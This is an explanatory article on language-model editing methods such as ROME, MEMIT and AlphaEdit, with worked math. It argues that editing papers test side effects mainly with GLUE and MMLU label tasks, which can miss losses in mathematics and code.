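# Do Model Edits Preserve General Capabilities? Language-Understanding Tests Compared with Tests of Code and Mathematical Reasoning

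## What a model edit is and how side effects are measured

Model editing techniques change particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. An edit alters a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model gives a new answer to one question and keeps its old answers to all others. Keeping the old answers is the harder part. Researchers now apply thousands of edits to a single model and check for side effects, mostly with short tests of language understanding. Those tests don't show whether the edited model can still write a program or solve a math problem.

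A model whose training text ends in 2023 completes the prompt "The President of the United States is" with "Joe Biden", but since January 2025 the right completion has been "Donald Trump". Retraining a large model costs far more than correcting one name is worth, and the name will go out of date again. Editing the model is cheaper. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections for 435 congressional seats, 36 governorships and 35 Senate seats into GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The edited model favoured the new name on every edited prompt and on 94% of rephrased ones.

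### The layer as a memory

A language model of this type passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running vector for that token. Part of the layer, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time with two weight matrices. The first matrix and a non-linear function turn the running vector into a vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the block's output $v$:

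$$Wk \approx v$$

Locate-then-edit methods treat $W$ as a memory. The vector $k$ is a key that stands for a subject, here the United States, and $v$ is the value the layer adds about that subject, including who its president is. To change the fact, these methods change $W$ so that the same key returns a different value. But all keys share the same matrix, and if its inputs have $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ keys can be independent. When keys overlap, changing the value for one also changes the values for others.

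The "locate" step decides which layer to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a true statement through GPT-2 XL and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored internal states from the clean run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore chose to edit $W$ in a middle feed-forward block.

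### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which comes from the same paper, changes one fact at a time. It first computes the key $k_*$ for "the United States" by averaging the layer's keys over about twenty random lead-in texts. Next it searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Donald Trump", with a penalty that keeps completions of "The United States is a" close to what they were. No weight has changed yet. ROME then looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old keys $K$ and values $V$ as well as possible while returning $v_*$ exactly:

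$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The solution is a single formula:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}, \qquad C = KK^T$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the change along directions that are common among the old keys. Nobody can list the keys that a model stored during training, so the ROME paper estimates $C$ from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text. Such a sample is a preservation set, which is the text or facts a method uses to estimate what it must not disturb.

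MEMIT, the method behind the election experiment, writes many facts at once. Stack the new keys and values into matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$, and let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old ones. MEMIT picks the change $\Delta$ that minimizes the total squared error over both groups:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Here $C_0$ is again estimated from Wikipedia text, and it is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, except that ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly, while MEMIT only penalizes the error in storing it. In MEMIT, $\lambda$ therefore controls the trade-off between preserving old facts and storing new ones. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on GPT-J, the model preserved unedited facts and fluency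 better, but the edits were less effective. They chose $\lambda = 15{,}000$ and spread each change over six layers.

AlphaEdit replaces the bargain with a prohibition. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, build $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for the directions that these keys do not use, which are the directions in which $K_0K_0^T$ has an eigenvalue of zero. A projection matrix $P$ strips everything else out of the change. By construction

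$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

and every preserved key returns exactly what it returned before. Within that restriction the method minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where the middle term keeps the change small and $K_p$ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits, which the new edit should also leave alone. The resulting change is

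$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

In a real model the eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as unused. As a result, the equation $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ holds only approximately.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$, as a small example shows. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so each key maps to itself. The layer already stores two keys. Key $a = (1,0)$ stands for France and is in the preservation set. Key $b = (0,1)$ stands for something the sample missed. The key for the United States is $k = (1,1)$. It maps to $(1,1)$, which stands for "Biden", and the edit should make it map to $(3,1)$, which stands for "Trump".

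With $a$ as the only preserved key,

$$K_0K_0^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the change may act only on the second coordinate of a key. Leaving aside the term that keeps the change small, which would shrink it without turning it, the projected edit is

$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Without any projection, the smallest change that does the same job is $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$.

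| Key | Output before | After the projected edit | After the unprojected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$, United States (edited) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| $a$, France (in $K_0$) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| $b$, not in $K_0$ | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The projected edit leaves the output for France unchanged but shifts the output for $b$ twice as far as the unprojected edit does, because the projection moves the whole change into directions absent from the sample. The effect is the same whether $b$ belongs to a minor river or to a line in the middle of a Python function. A key outside the sample is still safe if it is a combination of sampled keys, as $(5,0)$ would be here. Only experiments can show how much of a model's other ability lies inside that protected region. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the method computes its projection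 once, from a fixed sample, so the guarantee is limited to what that sample covered.

### Single edits, batches and sequences

Correcting the president is one edit. Writing in all the winners of an election night at once is a batch: one calculation and one change to the weights. Sequential editing means applying edits one after another to the same model, singly or in batches, as someone would who updates a model after every election for years. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, write the process as

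$$W(t) = W(t-1) + \Delta(t)$$

After $T$ steps, the output for an unprotected key $b$ is off by $(\Delta(1) + \dots + \Delta(T))\,b$. This total grows roughly with the square root of $T$ if the individual errors point in random directions, because they partly cancel, and in proportion to $T$ if they share a direction. In both cases, an error too small to notice after one edit can become noticeable after thousands.

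MEMIT's formula adds another problem because its derivation assumes that the current weights already fit the old keys as well as possible. This is reasonable before the first batch of edits, but afterward the old keys return slightly wrong values, and the formula preserves those values rather than restoring the original ones. Wang and colleagues tracked the squared error on the preservation set, $\|W(t)K_0 - V_0\|^2$, in Llama 3 and found that it rose steadily over 10,000 edits with existing methods.

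Side effects can depend more on the number of editing steps than on the number of facts edited. In the MEMIT paper, a single batch of 10,000 edits to GPT-J lowered the share of neighbouring facts that the model still got right from 83.5% to 73.7%. Fang and colleagues used MEMIT to make only 2,000 edits to the same model, but in twenty batches of 100, and the share fell from 83.1% to 63.6%. The share fell about twice as much with a fifth as many edits, although the two results come from different groups and not from one controlled experiment. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also reports that the score on neighbouring facts kept falling as up to 2,000 MEMIT edits were made one at a time.

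### Fine-tuning, LoRA and external memory

The simplest alternative to locate-then-edit methods is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new sentence. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J for each fact in their ROME comparison, the new answer became more likely than the old one on every edited prompt, but the model got nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Limiting how much each weight could change prevented most of these errors, but the edit then worked on fewer than half of the rephrased prompts.

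LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $(W + BA)k$. Nothing in the method preserves the layer's outputs for old keys unless the person training it mixes old material into the training data.

External-memory methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately. SERAC keeps a list of edits and sends matching questions through a separate set of weights, GRACE keeps a codebook of corrections to the model's internal states, and MELO switches on small LoRA blocks when an input matches a stored edit. A question about the president should trigger the stored correction, while a request for a sorting function should run through the original model. The risk is in the matching step, which can apply a correction to an unrelated input or miss an input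 that needs one.

### Measuring the edit itself

Editing papers judge an edit mainly by three measures. Write $o^*$ for the new answer and $o^c$ for the old one.

Efficacy is whether the edit worked, usually measured as the share of edits for which the model gives $o^*$ a higher probability than $o^c$ on the edited prompt. For example, "Donald Trump" must be more probable than "Joe Biden" after "The President of the United States is". Generalization applies the same comparison to paraphrases, such as "The head of state of the US is". A paraphrase keeps the direction of the fact. The reversed statement, which starts from Trump and asks for the office, counts as a separate fact and needs its own edit. Specificity is whether related but unedited facts stayed the same. The model should still complete "The President of France is" with Emmanuel Macron and "The winner of the 2020 US presidential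 election was" with Biden.

Most papers take these prompts from two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME, contains 21,919 records. Each record specifies an edit to a false fact, so the model cannot have learned it in training. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its paraphrase prompts include "Gazi University is headquartered in". Its neighbourhood prompts name other organisations based in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber, for which the model must still rate Ankara as more likely than Glasgow.

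The other dataset, ZsRE, consists of questions with true answers. In a sample record, the edit is that the Panzer 58 entered service in 1958, and the specificity question is when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. ZsRE scoring is stricter because the right answer must be the model's top choice, not just more likely than one alternative. But its specificity test is laxer, since the question comes from a random unrelated record and spillover is most likely among closely related facts. Meng and colleagues concluded that the specificity score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

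CounterFact compares two answers, so a ruined model that ranks them at random will score about 50%. After 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL with MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes, Fang and colleagues recorded 50.8, 50.8 and 49.2 for efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact, and zero for all three on ZsRE.

CounterFact papers often add two measures of generated text. Fluency is the entropy of short word sequences, which drops when the model repeats itself. Consistency compares the model's text about the subject with Wikipedia text that fits the new answer. The entropy score is a coarse check even on prose. Fifteen volunteers who read samples for the ROME paper found text from the model edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from a fine-tuned model, a loss that the score did not reflect.

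These measures test only factual knowledge. A model could get full marks for efficacy, generalization and specificity and still be unable to add two numbers, because no prompt in either dataset requires a calculation or a line of code. The ROME paper notes that it does not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and the MEMIT paper explicitly excludes mathematical and procedural knowledge.

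### Measuring everything else

Researchers need other tests to measure how an edit affects general capability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edited facts. Many take theirs from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine English sentence tasks assembled from existing datasets. The table covers the ten tests that matter most for comparing language understanding with mathematics and code. The hummingbird pair comes from GLUE's diagnostic examples and the list function from HumanEval; the other items are invented in the style of each test.

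| Test | What the model has to do | Sample item | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | "A slow start, but the last hour is a joy." | positive |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same | "The Senate passed the bill on Friday." / "On Friday the bill cleared the Senate." | yes |
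| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical English | "The senator that I met him resigned." | no |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Decide whether one text implies another | "The governor, who won in 2022, resigned on Monday." / "The governor resigned." | yes |
| NLI (natural language inference; in GLUE, the MNLI task) | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying." / "I have never seen a hummingbird." | neither |
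| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Answer four-option exam questions from 57 subjects | "Who confirms US cabinet nominees? A: the House. B: the Senate. C: the Supreme Court. D: the states." | B |
| GSM8K | Solve a school word problem in several steps | "A clerk files 12 forms an hour for 3 hours, then 8 more. How many forms is that?" | a worked solution that ends in 44 |
| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from its first line and description | `incr_list`: return a list with every element increased by 1 | code that passes the tests |
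| MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) | Write a short Python function from a brief description | "Write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list." | code that passes the tests |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | "Describe Paris in three paragraphs without using a comma." | text that meets both conditions |

Here, the GLUE tasks and MMLU count as language-understanding tests because the model answers with a short label or an option letter. GSM8K, HumanEval, MBPP and IFEval are generative tests, in which the model must write a long answer. A program then checks the final number (GSM8K), runs the code (HumanEval and MBPP) or checks that the answer follows the instructions (IFEval).

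Most GLUE tasks use plain accuracy, but two of the tasks above have uneven classes and use additional or different measures. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so GLUE also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of paraphrases the model finds with the share of its paraphrase labels that are correct. CoLA uses a correlation coefficient that is zero for uninformed guessing.

Code is harder to score because very different programs can do the same job, so comparing each program with a reference answer would miss most correct solutions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore ran each program against unit tests, which give a function an input and check its output. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote every problem by hand because the models had trained on much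 of the public code on GitHub, which included solutions to older problems.

The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate $n$ programs per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that pass. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw $k$ programs from the $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those draws contain no working program. So for each problem

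$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With ten programs of which three work, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is $1 - 21/45$, or about 0.53. Many later papers report only pass@1 and let the model produce its single most likely program, in which case the score is just the share of problems solved. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) does this and also uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions with about 80 and 35 times as many tests, which catch programs that the original tests let through.

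Researchers measure side effects by running the same test before and after editing a model and comparing the scores. The later score divided by the earlier one is the model's retention, so a model that solved 60 HumanEval problems before editing and 45 afterwards has a retention of 75%. Retention means little when the first score is close to zero, so testing whether edits destroy programming ability requires a model that could program before it was edited. This limits what researchers can learn from older models. GPT-J, which is often used in editing experiments, solved about 11% of HumanEval when Chen and colleagues tested it, and the GPT models without special training on code solved almost none.

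## Which tests editing papers use

In the first half of 2024, researchers' early checks for side effects included running GSM8K, a mathematics test, on edited models. By the end of that year, the usual set had become five GLUE tasks plus MMLU, all language-understanding tests. Most authors have used that set since, while the number of edits per model has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands.

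### The early tests

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B on eight tasks before and after editing with four methods. One task, GSM8K, tests mathematics, and none involves code. RTE and SST come from the GLUE family. The other five are Natural Questions (factual questions with no supporting text), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MuTual (choosing the best next line of a dialogue from four), SAMSum (summarizing a chat) and CoNLL03 (finding the names in a sentence). Each prompt contained an instruction and a problem, without worked examples, and the model had to write its answer.

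The same paper introduced RECT, an add-on that keeps the entries of an edit that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the others to zero. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with that paper, presented PRUNE, a method that shrinks the largest components of the accumulated weight change. It cut the list of tests to GSM8K, SAMSum, Natural Questions and RTE. Two of these four still required the model to write more than a phrase.

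At this stage the choice of test hardly mattered, because the damage was large enough to show up on any test. Gu and colleagues found that a single edit with KN, an early method that adjusts individual neurons, brought models close to zero on all eight tasks. In the PRUNE experiments, 100 MEMIT edits made one at a time brought LLaMA-2 7B close to zero on all four tasks. The choice matters once a method keeps some scores stable, because readers then take those scores as evidence about abilities that nobody measured.

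### How six tasks became the usual set

Fang and colleagues compared their method, AlphaEdit, with RECT and PRUNE as baselines but used a different set of tests from those papers: SST, MRPC, CoLA, RTE, NLI and MMLU. Only SST and RTE remained from the original eight, and GSM8K was dropped. They said the six tests evaluate the edited model's "intrinsic knowledge" and did not discuss the change. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit kept all six scores at their original level through 3,000 edits, and they concluded that the projection protects general capability as well as stored facts.

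Fang and colleagues describe all six as GLUE tasks, but MMLU is a separate benchmark that other researchers published later. MMLU is also the only one of the six that includes any mathematics, though the model only has to choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

Later papers reuse the GLUE label along with the tasks. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that produces the weight changes. It also counts MMLU among six GLUE tests, and three of its authors had worked on AlphaEdit. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) adjusts the value that an edit aims for according to how much of it the constraints on the weights allow. It repeats the description of the tests but shares no author with either paper. Since separate groups made the same small mistake, they probably took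 the set from earlier editing papers and not from the benchmarks themselves.

Other papers name MMLU correctly and otherwise keep the same set of tests. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) restricts each edit to directions specific to its subject and its new answer, and averages the same six scores. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rescales every new value vector to a fixed length so that the weights don't keep growing, and plots the six scores over 20,877 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most edits, 30,000, and uses the fewest tests, since it leaves out MMLU. Its method, StableEdit, normalizes the training signal for each edit with running statistics from all earlier edits.

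| Paper and method | Date | Model in the capability tests | Edits | Capability tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, RECT | January 2024 | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B, LLaMA-2 7B | From one upward, singly and in batches | GSM8K, RTE, SST, Natural Questions, BoolQ, MuTual, SAMSum, CoNLL03 | Each task's own measure |
| Ma and colleagues, PRUNE | May 2024 | GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Up to a few hundred | GSM8K, SAMSum, Natural Questions, RTE | Each task's own measure |
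| Fang and colleagues, AlphaEdit | October 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | SST, MRPC, CoLA, RTE, NLI, MMLU | F1 |
| Li and colleagues, RLEdit | February 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | The same six | F1 |
| Park and colleagues, SUIT | 2025 | Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-J, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1,000, and 5,000 in a longer run | The same six | Average of six F1 scores |
| Liu and colleagues, MetaKE | 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | The same six | F1 |
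| Liu and colleagues, Norm Anchors | 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-J | 20,877 | The same six | F1 |
| Ma and colleagues, StableEdit | 2026 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30,000 | Five, without MMLU | F1 |

There are exceptions. The evaluations of two other editing methods, NMKE and CrispEdit, include mathematics, and that of a third, RLSEdit, includes code.

### Most of the extra tests are about facts

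Papers that measure general capabilities only with the six tasks still run other tests. Fang and colleagues add three datasets. One is used to check long passages about an edited subject, and another, MQuAKE, contains questions that chain several facts together. After an edit changes who the US president is, for example, a question might ask for the president's spouse. Park and colleagues check whether an edit survives when unrelated text comes before the question, and whether it carries over to facts that depend on it. Liu and colleagues also test their norm-anchoring method on MQuAKE and on two streams of recent and biographical facts.

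All of this strengthens the evidence about the edit itself but adds very little about skills. The StableEdit results include a column called "Reasoning", which is easy to misread. It comes from WikiBigEdit, a large collection of changes to Wikidata, and tests multi-hop questions like the one about the president's spouse, which a model can answer without doing any arithmetic.

The same is true of another common check. The papers on AlphaEdit, MetaKE, Norm Anchors and StableEdit all reduce the model's internal states before and after editing to two dimensions and plot them as two clouds of points. They take overlap between the clouds as a sign that the edits left the model's internal workings intact. In all four, the points come from 1,000 factual prompts. AlphaEdit's preservation set covers such prompts best, and a plot of them can't show what happened to keys from code or calculations.

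### How a label becomes a score

A label test needs a rule for turning the model's output into a label. The tester can let the model write and then look for a permitted word, such as "positive", or choose the permitted word to which the model gives the highest probability. The second rule always produces a label, even from a ruined model, so such a model should score near chance.

Gu and colleagues had their models write the answers, and some published scores make sense only if the models were tested this way. RTE has two possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same one would be right about half the time. In one PRUNE experiment, Ma and colleagues used plain ROME to edit the definitions of concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. RTE accuracy was 24.7% after 20 edits, 0.7% after 50 and zero after 100. The model had most likely stopped writing anything that counted as an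 answer, since it could hardly have picked the wrong one every time.

The steep falls in later papers probably have the same cause. Fang and colleagues report that the older methods approach zero on all six tasks after about 2,000 edits, and the plots for MetaKE and Norm Anchors show similar drops. Such a fall means that the model can no longer produce a readable label, whereas if the score stays level, the model still produces readable labels and chooses among them about as well as before.

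From AlphaEdit onward the papers in the table report F1 for every task. For one label, let $P$ be the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and $R$ the share of items with that label that the model finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A task with two or more labels has one F1 score per label, and papers can combine these scores in several ways. Suppose an edited model answers "yes" to every pair in MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. For "yes", $P$ is 0.68 and $R$ is 1, so F1 is 0.81. For "no", F1 is zero. Out of 100, the same answers would score 81 if a paper reports only the "yes" score, 40 if it takes the plain average of the two labels, and 55 if it weights the average by how common each label is.

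AlphaEdit does not specify which version of F1 it uses in its task descriptions or its list of metrics. This matters little for comparisons within one paper, provided the same code scores the model before and after editing, but an F1 of 70 in one paper may not be equivalent to an F1 of 70 in another. Readers also cannot compare these scores directly with ordinary benchmark results, because GLUE and MMLU do not score every task by F1. Using F1 is most misleading for CoLA, because a model that calls every sentence grammatical can get a respectable F1 but not a respectable score on the official correlation measure.

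The averages that Park and colleagues publish show how much scores depend on these details. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 63.4 and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct only 28.9, while picking labels at random would average about 43 over the six tasks. Qwen2.5 is no worse than random at judging film reviews, so its low score must mean that it often gave no readable label or kept repeating one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits its average rose to 34.8, but it kept only 9.2% of the neighbouring facts it had known, so it is hard to read the rise as an improvement in general capability.

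Fine-tuning GPT-J on 1,000 facts lowered its capability average only from 24.3 to 24.2, a retention of more than 99%. Over the same edits, its fluency score fell from 621 to 334, meaning its text had become very repetitive, and only 5.3% of neighbouring facts survived. The capability average barely fell because it was so low to begin with that the model had little measured ability to lose. Llama 3 had a good starting score, yet MEMIT still kept 96% of its capability average while losing more than 70% of the neighbouring facts.

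Sample size also affects whether a test can detect a loss. For PRUNE, Ma and colleagues write only that "some examples were randomly sampled" from each dataset. If true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 items and 1.4 with 1,000. Using the same items before and after editing removes some of this noise, since items that are hard for the original model are usually hard for the edited one. Still, with 100 items, a loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

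The older papers also report scores that are hard to interpret. In the experiment on concept definitions, LLaMA-2 7B scores about 90 on GSM8K when PRUNE is added to ROME. Meta's figure for the unedited model is about 15%, so the 90 can't be accuracy on a random sample of GSM8K. It may be a score relative to the unedited model, or the sample may have consisted of problems that the model could already solve. Editing researchers had therefore not yet reported this test clearly when mathematics was dropped from the usual set.

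### Why authors keep the set

The papers explain their choice of tests briefly, by appeal to convention. Ma and colleagues picked their four tasks for PRUNE "following previous work". Li and colleagues list as a limitation of RLEdit that their evaluation "follows conventional datasets from existing model editing literature" and concentrates on factual knowledge. For its main comparison, MetaKE adopts "the same sequential editing protocol established by" the AlphaEdit paper. None of these reasons is an argument that sentence classification can stand in for mathematics or code.

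A few authors state the limits of their tests. Ma and colleagues called for "more downstream tasks" after PRUNE. Fang and colleagues note that nobody had yet tried AlphaEdit on large reasoning models, and they mention mathematics as an ability that null-space projection might one day improve. The StableEdit paper says its GLUE scores show "broad linguistic competence", which is a fair description, though the same paragraph also refers to general capabilities.

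The practical reasons for using the set are better than the stated ones. One practical reason is that it takes little compute to run. A model writes only a token or two for a label, but often a hundred or more for a worked solution to a GSM8K problem, and code also needs a safe place to run. The difference matters more when a paper plots a curve instead of reporting only a final score. Park and colleagues measured capability every 100 edits up to 5,000, which makes 50 checkpoints for each method. In MetaKE, Liu and colleagues tested every 500 edits and plotted seven methods. Such curves show when a model starts to fail, but running a long test at every point would take a lot of compute.

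The time a mathematics test takes is a reason not to run one at every checkpoint, but a weak reason for never running one. According to timings in the StableEdit paper, AlphaEdit needs about six seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, so 3,000 edits take five hours. Testing the edited model on 200 GSM8K problems would require perhaps 30,000 tokens of output, which the same machine can produce in well under an hour. Testing time matters more for fast editors. StableEdit needs a tenth of a second per edit and makes 30,000 edits in about 50 minutes, so testing can take longer than editing. Even then, it would be practical to run one mathematics test before the first edit and one after the last.

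The set also makes papers somewhat easier to compare, since a new method can appear on the same six plots as AlphaEdit and MEMIT, but results for the same method can differ a lot between groups. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with PRUNE, Fang and colleagues report 24.8% efficacy on ZsRE, while MetaKE reports 0.5%. For GPT-J the order is reversed, with 0.2% in the first paper and 25.6% in the second. Fang and colleagues had to write their own version of PRUNE because its code was not public, which may explain part of the gap. Researchers who want a fair comparison therefore have to rerun the older methods, and once they have the edited models they can run any test on all of them.

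Editing papers used to have another good reason to leave out tests of math and code, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had very little ability in either to lose. That reason doesn't apply to Llama 3 8B, which most of the capability curves since AlphaEdit come from. It could solve school word problems and write short functions before editing.

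## Why language-understanding scores could stay level while other skills fall

How much a level GLUE score tells us about programming depends on whether edits hurt every skill at once and whether every test reflects the harm equally. If both were true, the six usual tasks would be enough. Neither is safe to assume, though some of the reasons for doubt are much better than others.

### Errors compound over long answers

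A model answers an SST item with a single token, but it may write 150 tokens to solve a GSM8K problem. Suppose the original model gets each token right with probability $p = 0.999$, and editing lowers this to $p' = 0.995$. If every token has to be right and errors are independent, an answer of $L$ tokens is right with probability $p^L$ before editing and $p'^L$ afterward, so

$$\text{retention} = \left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^L$$

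| Tokens in the answer | Right before editing | Right after editing | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| 150 | 86.1% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 22.2% | 30.0% |

On a label test with 1,000 items, these edits would lose about four right answers, too few to notice, but on 150-token solutions they would lower the score by almost half. Tests with longer factual answers would reveal little more than label tests. The specificity test of Park and colleagues requires the edited model to reproduce exactly the first one to four tokens of its old answer, and four tokens is still near the top of the table, where the loss is small.

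If damage works this way, problems with long solutions should suffer more than problems with short ones, even within a single benchmark. But the assumption that every token has to be right is too strict. In the problem about the clerk who files 12 forms an hour, the model can write either "so" or "therefore" without harm, but writing 38 for 12 × 3 makes the answer wrong unless the model corrects it. If only ten of the 150 tokens are decisive, retention is 96%, not 55%. Code tolerates fewer mistakes, because one missing bracket or misspelled variable name can stop a program from running.

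Real errors also cluster in hard problems. Suppose the average error rate after editing is still 0.5% per token, but all the errors fall in a fifth of the problems, where the rate is 2.5%. The model then solves all the other problems and about 80% overall, compared with 47% when the errors are spread evenly. A model can also correct its own errors. If it corrected half of them, it would get 69% of the 150-token solutions right, although edits may also damage its ability to spot mistakes.

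So compounding makes a gap between the two kinds of test likely, but the calculation can't determine its size. The same small rise in the error rate could lower the score by a few points or by half.

### Supplying the answer or letting the model write it

Experiments on edited facts show that scores depend heavily on whether the model has to build on its own output. Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model once over the whole text and checks its prediction at each position. One wrong token can't cause another, because the model always sees the correct text before the token it is predicting. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model sees "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts the surname, even if it would have written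 "Wilhelm Wundt" by itself.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this with free generation. For each of 3,000 questions, they edited the answer into a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B and put an instruction before the question. They then made the test more realistic one step at a time. The first two columns give the share of tokens that match the correct answer. In the last two, another language model judges whether the whole answer is right.

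| Method | Correct answer supplied | Model writes, text cut at the answer's length | Same text, judged as a whole | Model writes until a normal stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |

Free generation alone lowers the scores by 8 to 14 points, although these answers are only a few tokens long. The largest drop comes from letting the model continue past the end of the answer. It keeps repeating the name "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", or gives the right date for April Fools' Day and then adds something false. Some of this may be normal for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which isn't trained to give short replies. The gap was far wider after 1,000 edits made one at a time, when the fine-tuned model scored 92.5% under the usual editing evaluation and 22.9% under the realistic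 one.

These scores all concern edited facts, so they don't measure the loss of other skills. But when a model gives a GLUE label, as when it is scored on a supplied answer, it has written nothing beforehand that could mislead it. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) edited a singer's voice type to "mezzo-srano", a misspelling in the dataset. Two of the edited models began with the right word and then repeated "-srano" without stopping. A model that loops like this could still get full marks on a one-token label, but it would never finish a proof or a program.

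### Margins that shrink without changing the answer

A label test records only which option the model rates most probable. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 90% for a film review and "negative" 10%. After 1,000 edits the split is 55 to 45, and after 1,200 it is 48 to 52. The margin, the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, falls from 2.20 to 0.20 to −0.08. Most of the drop happens in the first 1,000 edits, but the score for this item changes only in the last 200.

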